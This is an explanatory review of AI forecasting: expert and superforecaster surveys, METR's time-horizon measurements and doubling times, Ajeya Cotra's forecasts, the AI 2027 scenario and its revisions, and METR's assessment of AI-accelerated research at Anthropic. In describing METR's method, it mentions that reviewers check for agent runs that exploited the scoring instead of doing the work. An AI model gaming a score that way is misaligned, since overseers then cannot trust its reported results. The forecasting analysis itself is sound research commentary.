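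A later experiment makes it less clear that the risk really rose fivefold. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, describe a trial run by the non-profit Active Site, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Chance decided who could use language models as well as the internet. Before the results were known to them, 77 superforecasters and experts predicted how many novices would complete the three main tasks:

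| Group | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant. Forecasters had therefore overestimated how much mid-2025 models would help novices, whereas earlier forecasters had underestimated the models' test scores. Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least, although the samples were small. A model that matches specialists on a test may still not make novices more successful in a laboratory.

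The same forecasters put the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, even though the definition was slightly broader than in the earlier study and o3 had already met that study's condition. The earlier experts' conditional estimate would have implied a starting point of about 1.5%. The later forecasters were different people, their estimates varied enormously, and some may not have known about o3's result. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt that people will revise their forecasts as a conditional estimate implies. When 65 of the later forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results, the median fell to 0.2%.

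### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A single survey cannot show whether forecasters change their minds as AI improves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, a series of monthly surveys that the institute plans to run for three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people working in industry and researchers at policy organisations. Because many panellists answer more than one survey, the institute can distinguish a change of opinion from a change in who replied.

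In the eighth wave of its panel survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. Respondents answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half of the gap between the two groups in nine months. The public's average hardly moved. Although the experts' and superforecasters' averages rose, most panellists stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

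The panel also forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The institute defined this as a commercial system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if so, expected it in 2050. Because the 2050 date is conditional on that agreement, the overall probability reaches 50% later, at around 2057. The conditional probability must by then be 62.5% (0.5/0.8), and the experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

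Questions about what the panel itself will believe are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* corrected its description of one such question after readers objected.

Some of LEAP's short-range forecasts have already proved too low. In late 2025 the median expert forecast scores of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that this set had only 15 problems, so the score meant five correct answers. The experts' forecast for 2026 was therefore off by about three problems, although GPT-5.2 reached the score about five years earlier than they had expected.

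Later waves have covered longer-range subjects. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes catastrophes and cybercrime, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes longer lives.

AI systems now make forecasts too. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended a straight line through models' scores on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test, and projected that the models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Simple extrapolation again did well. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI systems had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters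 still led a team of the best AI systems on Metaculus, but by a margin far too small to be statistically significant. Analysts can now use AI forecasts alongside those of experts and superforecasters, although Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers it an open question how well AI systems make conditional forecasts.

LEAP's clearest early miss is the spring 2026 forecast of the time horizon at 80% success. The starting figure was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's median and was less than half an hour short of the other two, with almost eight months of the year left.

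Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 takes about 1.2 doublings (log₂(3.4/1.5)). Over the roughly eight months from the start of the survey to the end of the year, this implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to the pace of 2019 to 2025. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November, the horizon would have grown to about 7.5 hours. The out-of-date starting figure contributed nearly as much to the error as the slow pace did. Starting from 3.1 hours in May, even a seven-month doubling time would have given about 6.7 hours by the end of December.

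The same experts expected the horizon at 80% success to reach eight hours in 2030, while superforecasters expected 2028 and the public 2037. At a seven-month doubling time, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026 would reach eight hours around September 2027. The experts' forecast of 2030 makes sense only if they expected progress to slow considerably after 2026, but some may not have compared their two answers.

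## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI completes

In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, extending the current trend was about as accurate as a typical expert's forecasts. For AI, forecasters most often extend the trend in METR's time horizon. This requires a starting level and a growth rate, and METR has revised its estimates of both.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the time horizon as a way to express what AI systems can do in human terms. METR calculates it in five steps:

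1. METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents.
2. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of each task. If two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the length is two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
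3. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
5. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve is a logistic function. If t is the length of a task, H is the 50% horizon and b is a number that sets how steeply success falls, the chance of success is

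p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

When t equals H, the chance of success is one half. For an 80% chance, (t/H)^b must equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is H divided by 4^(1/b). If a model has a 50% horizon of five hours and b is 2/3, then 4^(1/b) is 8 and the 80% horizon is about 38 minutes. The same curve gives the model a 20% chance of completing a 40-hour task.

A model can consistently succeed at some tasks and consistently fail at others, even when their length is close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm whose projects resemble the tasks that GPT-5 always completed could rely on it much more than its horizon suggests.

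The result also depends on how METR measures human times. METR averages only the successful human attempts, but a task that many professionals fail is probably harder than that average implies. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. This barely affects the doubling time, because it raises old and new models' horizons alike. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's strongest professionals tended to attempt the hardest tasks, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

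### From seven months to 3.6

METR estimates growth by plotting the horizons of record-setting models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitting a straight line. In March 2025, this gave a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019. An exponential trend fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

Within months, some forecasters suspected that growth had sped up. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Before then, ryan_greenblatt had thought even faster growth was possible. Some arguments for very fast progress had implied a horizon of around eight hours by that August, over three times GPT-5's. On METR's central estimates, Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours the following February, about six months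 later than those arguments had implied.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, changed the tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of these. The new doubling times depend heavily on which models one includes:

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
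|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changes because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. Most of the difference between the seven-month and three-month doubling times comes from the starting year. On the original tasks alone, starting in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time from 196 days to 109.

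The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 because METR retested 14 of the 33 models it had already measured. It added no new models. The original GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 minutes to 320. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon therefore went from 54 times GPT-4's to 91 times, which adds about 0.77 doublings to the 32 months between their releases. GPT-4's lower estimate accounts for 0.63 of these, or about four-fifths. If GPT-5 were used as the newer model instead, the two revisions would contribute equally, because its horizon rose by 55%.

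METR considers the new tasks an improvement, but suspects that they differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones and therefore measure a slightly different trend. The new doubling time is within the old one's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. The January update mostly reflects a better measurement of past AI progress rather than a recent speedup.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is shorter than January's estimate for models since 2023 but longer than its estimate for models since 2024, so it does not establish that growth sped up during 2026, though it does suggest that growth remained fast. It implies tenfold growth a year, the same rate that *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on version 1.1, had calculated from the January data. The commentary predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers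 were using a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. METR's November estimate shows no such slowdown yet.

Growth has been faster since 2023, and Epoch AI found that two trends, one for reasoning models and one for other models, described the data best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. If that is right, forecasters should extend the reasoning models' trend and ignore the years before it. But several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, and they would give different forecasts.

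The other explanation is that the scale is uneven. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that if benchmarks can only rank models, without measuring how much better one is than another, they cannot show whether progress is accelerating. Time horizons are measured in hours, but doubling one may be harder at some lengths than at others. For example, Nguyen and Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI.

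That flat stretch does not explain the recent acceleration, however, because growth was faster after it than during it. On version 1.1, models went from 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to 60 minutes in February 2025, passing through most of the stretch and doubling every 5.7 months. They then went from 60 minutes to 320 in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months. This comparison uses only three models, and the interval for the last one is 170 to 729 minutes.

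### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. The record was about five hours, and slightly less than two doublings a year would have brought it to a little under 20 hours by then. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

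Reaching 24 hours by the end of 2026, 13 months after the release of Opus 4.5, would require a doubling time of 5.7 months, and reaching 40 hours would require one of 4.3 months. Fifteen days after Cotra's forecast, METR published version 1.1, which put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months. Cotra had treated 40 hours as a fairly fast outcome, but it now required only that the published trend continue.

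In February METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 14.5 hours. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its calculations, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66. Cotra didn't take the number literally, but other evidence persuaded her. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. AI agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. On 5 March she replaced her forecast with a guess that the horizon on tasks like METR's would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anybody could measure it.

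The new guess did not require much acceleration. Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months takes a doubling time of 3.3 months, slightly shorter than METR's November estimate. But the guess did depend on the 12-hour figure being about right. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, 12 hours would grow to 82 in ten months, while 5.3 hours would grow to 36 and 66 hours to about 450.

Measuring an existing model had become about as uncertain as forecasting a year of progress. If the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the interval for Opus 4.6 implies a central 60% range about 1.6 doublings wide. Cotra's range for the end of the year, 15 to 40 hours, was 1.4 doublings wide. Any forecast starting from Opus 4.6 should have had a much wider range than hers.

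### Which tasks decide the forecast

The task set that Cotra used in January could not show whether either forecast was right. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the famous chart "might be obsolete soon". A month later, METR added its notice about measurements above 16 hours, and even Cotra's 20th percentile was near that limit.

Only METR's newer task set could be used to decide between the two forecasts. It includes far longer tasks than the old ones, and Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours on those with checkable answers. If growth continues at the 3.6-month pace, the record will be about 35 hours at the end of December. Both figures are within Cotra's January range and far below 100 hours, so her January forecast looks more accurate than her March revision on METR's current measure.

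The March guess of 100 hours could still prove closer than the 24-hour figure if the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks of the same length. In that case, the best model's horizon on tasks like the old ones would be longer than the reported 27 hours. The March guess is closer if that horizon is more than about 49 hours, which is 1.8 times the reported horizon and the halfway point between 24 and 100 on a logarithmic scale.

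A difference of that size is plausible. The increase from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours in November 2025 to 27 hours a year later is only 2.3 doublings, or one about every five months. At METR's reported pace, the horizon would have grown tenfold in that time. Either growth in the past year was slower than the fitted trend, or Opus 4.5 would score only about 2.7 hours on the new tasks, half its earlier result. If Opus 4.5 would score that low, the best model's horizon on the old scale would be about 54 hours, slightly closer to the March guess. Testing Opus 4.5 on the new tasks would largely settle which explanation is right.

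Even a perfect set of longer tasks might not measure quite the same thing as shorter tasks do. Cotra points out that it is almost impossible for several people to divide up the debugging of one failing test, but fairly easy for them to divide up a month-long project. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, but many large software projects may be closer to such a collection than they look. If so, an AI system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size by assigning the parts to copies of itself, and the horizon would suddenly grow much faster than in any past trend.

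Cotra thinks dividing a long project into smaller tasks probably won't fully work, because people who understand the whole project contribute something that written instructions don't capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. One of her colleagues proposed measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person. The two measures have given similar results on METR's tasks so far, but they could soon differ. Forecasters would then need to specify whether "100 hours" means the time one person would need or the time a large team would need.

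Forecasters who rely on a measure that may soon change can name the version of the test and say what will happen if its maintainers replace it. They can also forecast a ratio, such as how many times longer the best horizon will be than Opus 4.5's, with both models measured on the same tasks. That question would still work if METR replaced all of its tasks. Cotra's 24 hours was about 4.8 times Opus 4.5's horizon, and her 100 hours was about 20 times.

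A ratio removes only errors that affect both models equally. On the original tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's, but on version 1.1 it was only 1.5 times. Absolute thresholds can be even less reliable. Someone who bet in 2025 that GPT-5's horizon was longer than 180 minutes would have lost on the original tasks, where it was 138 minutes, and won on version 1.1, where it was 214. Whoever writes the question should therefore also specify whether later corrections count.

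### Horizons on real work

A forecast of METR's horizon can be right and still mislead a firm about its own projects. The comparison that Naam made with real work inside OpenAI and Google, mentioned earlier, covers three benchmark-based figures, all at 80% success:

| Benchmark-based figure | Compared with OpenAI's internal work | Compared with Google's internal work |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon converted from a capability index, for the same models | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
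| The AI 2027 scenario, a detailed forecast from 2025 | 111 times | 114 times |
| Horizon converted from the index, for the leading model on 1 September | 133 times | 177 times |

Dividing the last row's converted horizon of 26.7 hours by the two ratios gives an internal horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the scenario would imply.

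METR's own caveats give reason to expect the gap in levels. METR expects horizons on economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, and has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. Agents also do much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it. A March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes* found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

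A difference in growth rate would matter more than a constant gap. If the real-work horizon is always one thirty-third of the benchmark horizon, it reaches any threshold about five doublings later. If the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the real-work horizon every seven, the ratio between them doubles about every seven months, and a forecast based on the benchmark gets steadily worse. Naam's evidence for slower growth covers only four months at one company. At METR's pace, the horizon should have a little more than doubled in that time, so the conclusion that growth is slower depends on whether one doubling failed to occur.

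### Replies to Naam

Naam's article lists three criticisms from readers: that the index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead of the other companies, and that some tasks are impossible.

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Converting a score into hours magnifies errors, because adding a fixed amount to the score multiplies the horizon. The converted figures also seem too high. Naam's 26.7 hours is for 80% success in September, but in November METR measured 27 hours at 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon.

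A direct measurement gives a smaller gap. METR's result for Anthropic's Mythos preview in May was 3.1 hours at 80% success, about 15 times as long as the 12 minutes at OpenAI and 21 times as long as the nine minutes at Google. The figures are for different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the 133-fold gap comes from the conversion and from AI progress after May, though a 15-fold gap is still almost four doublings.

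The criticism about Anthropic is hard to assess because, as Naam complains, the company has not published comparable data. METR's review of Anthropic's internal research found that AI was speeding up the work, but Anthropic had parts of the evidence redacted. Figures from OpenAI and Google don't measure how well Anthropic's models do on Anthropic's own projects.

Impossible tasks could greatly shorten a model's 80% horizon. Real work includes requests that nobody could fulfil, perhaps because the data do not exist or the idea is wrong. Suppose that 15% of tasks at every length are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, a model must then succeed on 0.80/0.85, or about 94%, of the possible ones. With the curve described earlier and b equal to 2/3, the same model's 80% horizon becomes eight times shorter, falling from H/8 to H/64. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, the model has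 no 80% horizon.

Impossible tasks shorten the 50% horizon much less than the 80% horizon. At 50%, the model needs to succeed on about 59% of the possible tasks, which shortens the horizon by a factor of only 1.7. Comparing the gap between benchmarks and real work at the two success rates would therefore help to test this criticism. If impossible tasks are the main cause of the gap, it should be several times smaller at 50% success than at 80%.

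Naam's figures are still relevant to a firm, because its projects may also include impossible requests. But the firm also needs to know how often its engineers would succeed at the same work. METR's horizon compares AI with people who completed the task. If people also fail at 15% of a company's tasks, an AI system's low score on those tasks is not a reason to prefer people.

### Tasks that depend on judgement

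Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks, but are weaker on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives two examples. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

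Training may explain part of the difference. Developers can use reinforcement learning on code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers immediately. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with the choice of a new research direction. METR's longer tasks with checkable answers do not measure that kind of work, so a horizon of 27 hours is not evidence that a model can decide what to research.

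Arguments that rely on this weakness can also become obsolete as models improve. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are getting better at tasks that are hard to score. But the time-horizon trend can't show when models will overcome the weakness, because METR's curve is based on attempts that clearly succeed or fail. The evaluation-design result can't show this either, since zero useful designs could mean that models are years from producing one or that the next model will.

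## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

A scenario forecast describes a possible future as a story, with events in order and often with dates and figures. It shows how one development might lead to another, which a trend line forecasting a single quantity doesn't do.

Extra detail may make a scenario more convincing, but it also makes it less probable, because all of the parts have to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

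A scenario's ending can be likely even if its exact sequence of events is unlikely. If one ends with AI systems taking over AI research, for example, that could also happen after a different series of events. An early detail that proves wrong therefore does little to refute the ending. Readers learn more by grading each prediction separately and checking whether events came earlier or later than predicted.

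### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about AI in each year from 2022 to 2026. He tried to make it as realistic as he could. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded the 35 predictions it found in the first three years:

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
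| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of Kokotajlo's predictions that were fully correct fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. His estimate of the computing power used in the largest training run of 2024, about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, was good. He wrongly predicted that excitement about AI would fade that year as the growth of chatbots slowed. The grader had the impression that his technical predictions were better than his social ones and that he had underestimated AI's capabilities. The Hypermind forecasters also underestimated AI's performance on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks that year.

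The grading was informal, took about an hour, relied mostly on intuition and counted sentences as vague as "The hype is building". The grader first checked the prediction about computing against a model that had used less than a tenth of the predicted amount, until a reader pointed out that Grok-2 had used about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Nobody graded another forecaster from 2021 by the same rules, so it is hard to say how unusual a score of 19 out of 35 is.

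### AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a more detailed scenario with many more figures. They presented it as "one of many possible futures" but said they were aiming for predictive accuracy. They wrote it one period at a time, threw away the first version and started again. It has two endings, one in which companies race ahead and one in which they slow down.

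In the AI 2027 scenario, a leading company builds AI systems that can do its programming, which speeds up its research. The faster research produces AI systems that can do the research themselves, and these build still better ones until AI far exceeds human ability. The whole process, from automated programming to superintelligence, takes place during 2027.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project now forecast three milestones along this chain:

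- An automated coder is an AI system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- With a superhuman AI researcher, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

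Many readers took the title "AI 2027" as a prediction that the scenario's events would all happen in 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note to clarify that 2027 had been their most likely single year when they published the scenario, but that their medians were "somewhat longer". For example, a forecaster might give a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 30%, and it doesn't pass 50% until 2029, which is the median.

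The note is correct, but the authors named AI 2027 after the year they considered most likely and added the explanation seven months later. Someone who remembers only the title remembers a date that the authors thought was probably too early.

### How the authors graded their scenario

During 2025, the authors moved their median forecasts to later dates. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was early 2032.

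*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario with what had happened. For each quantity, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated how fast it had changed relative to the prediction. They put the overall pace at about 65% of the predicted pace and judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

Progress on programming benchmarks was far behind the scenario, which had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. AI's effect on programmers' speed was behind schedule, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of its early-2025 level.

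The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped similar predictions and averaged over the groups, which gave between 58% and 66%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. A single error can also make a large difference. Progress on the time horizon was 66% as fast as in the graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained a mistake. Progress was 104% as fast as in a central run of the underlying model.

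In April 2025, the start of 2027 was 21 months away and the end was 33 months away. At 65% of the predicted pace, these intervals become about 32 and 51 months, which puts the move from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

They later raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%, and by August to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, the same calculation without the adjustment gives August 2027 to December 2028.

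### The revisions of 2026

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts earlier. They had switched to METR's revised time horizons and now thought the doubling time was 4 to 4.5 months, down from 5.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a steady trend with a four-month doubling time, that reduction alone brings the forecast forward by about six months (4 × log₂3). Kokotajlo based it on his judgement of one model rather than on a measurement of what an automated coder needs.

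By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) conceded that the method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

The simplest version of their speedup model takes the amount by which AI multiplies programmers' speed, subtracts one, and assumes that the result grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the excess over one was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes

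5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months

Starting from a speedup of 2 gives May 2028, but the starting figure is very uncertain. METR had found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study, but thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 gives May 2029, and starting from 4 gives autumn 2027.

The authors found it encouraging that all of their methods gave similar dates. In November they made a much larger change:

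| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 | less than 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | probably in 2027 | probably in 2027 |

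*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all its authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development substantially. They give a 35% to 65% chance that a top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. The condition matters because the article also calls for such a slowdown, and a forecast can affect its own outcome by persuading people to act.

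### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The main reason for the November change was METR's study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal benchmark scores, training data and staffing figures. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

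METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's team was not unanimous.

The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. The lower estimate could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or that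 other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

Lifland and colleagues put the part due to AI at 1.7 times the historical pace. This is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.3 for a total acceleration of 1.4, and 2.4 for a total acceleration of 3.

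A speedup of 1.7 in overall progress requires researchers to work much more than 1.7 times as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the redacted evidence, explains why for the simpler case of a full doubling. Progress comes from better software, at rate s, and more training compute, at rate c. If c stays the same while total progress doubles, the new rate of software progress is

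2(s + c) − c = 2s + c

If software and compute have contributed equally, software progress must triple. If compute has contributed half as much as software, software progress must rise 2.5-fold. But researchers also need compute for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, software progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experimental compute. Tripling software progress with no extra experimental compute therefore takes nine times as much labour.

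Cotra first estimates a range of four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because easy ideas run out faster when research speeds up. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times as fast, which is close to Cotra's figure. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

### Evidence that readers cannot see

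Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR was free to give its main conclusions and to describe the missing material in general terms. That material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause of the current acceleration, so readers can't check the 80% figure for themselves.

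Outsiders can at least examine the published graph of Anthropic's index. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader of the forum LessWrong fitted it in several other ways. Two of these fits combined a one-off jump for Anthropic's Mythos models with later growth at about 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier rate. The graph therefore supports a real acceleration but doesn't establish its size or cause.

METR's conclusion is also evidence in itself, in the way that a doctor's diagnosis is evidence for a patient who can't read the scan. How much it should change a reader's mind depends on how often METR would reach the same conclusion if it were false. Suppose that a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI has sped up progress by 1.7 times or more, and that METR would report this 80% of the time if it were true. If METR would also report it 20% of the time when it was false, the reader's probability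 should rise to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

If METR would report the claim 40% of the time even when it was false, the probability rises only to 46%. Redaction makes this error rate hard to judge because outsiders cannot look for mistakes.

METR's record gives some grounds for trust. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's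 early-warning threshold. In that case, outsiders with access gave the public a more accurate picture than the company had.

There are also reasons for caution. METR disclosed that a member of its team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

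Cotra and the AI Futures Project both expect faster progress because of METR's report, so their forecasts are not independent evidence. If METR is wrong, both are probably wrong. The AI Futures Project supports its forecast with several other extrapolations, which give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but these also rely heavily on data from Anthropic and reports by its staff.

### Criticisms of the forecast

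Some of the earliest criticism came from people who had worked on AI 2027. The company FutureSearch helped write the scenario's forecast of when AI would automate coding, but expected the later milestones to take much longer. Its *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) argues that experiments can take weeks or months, however fast the programming is. FutureSearch also thought that leading companies might put their resources into consumer products rather than research, and that governments would have time to intervene.

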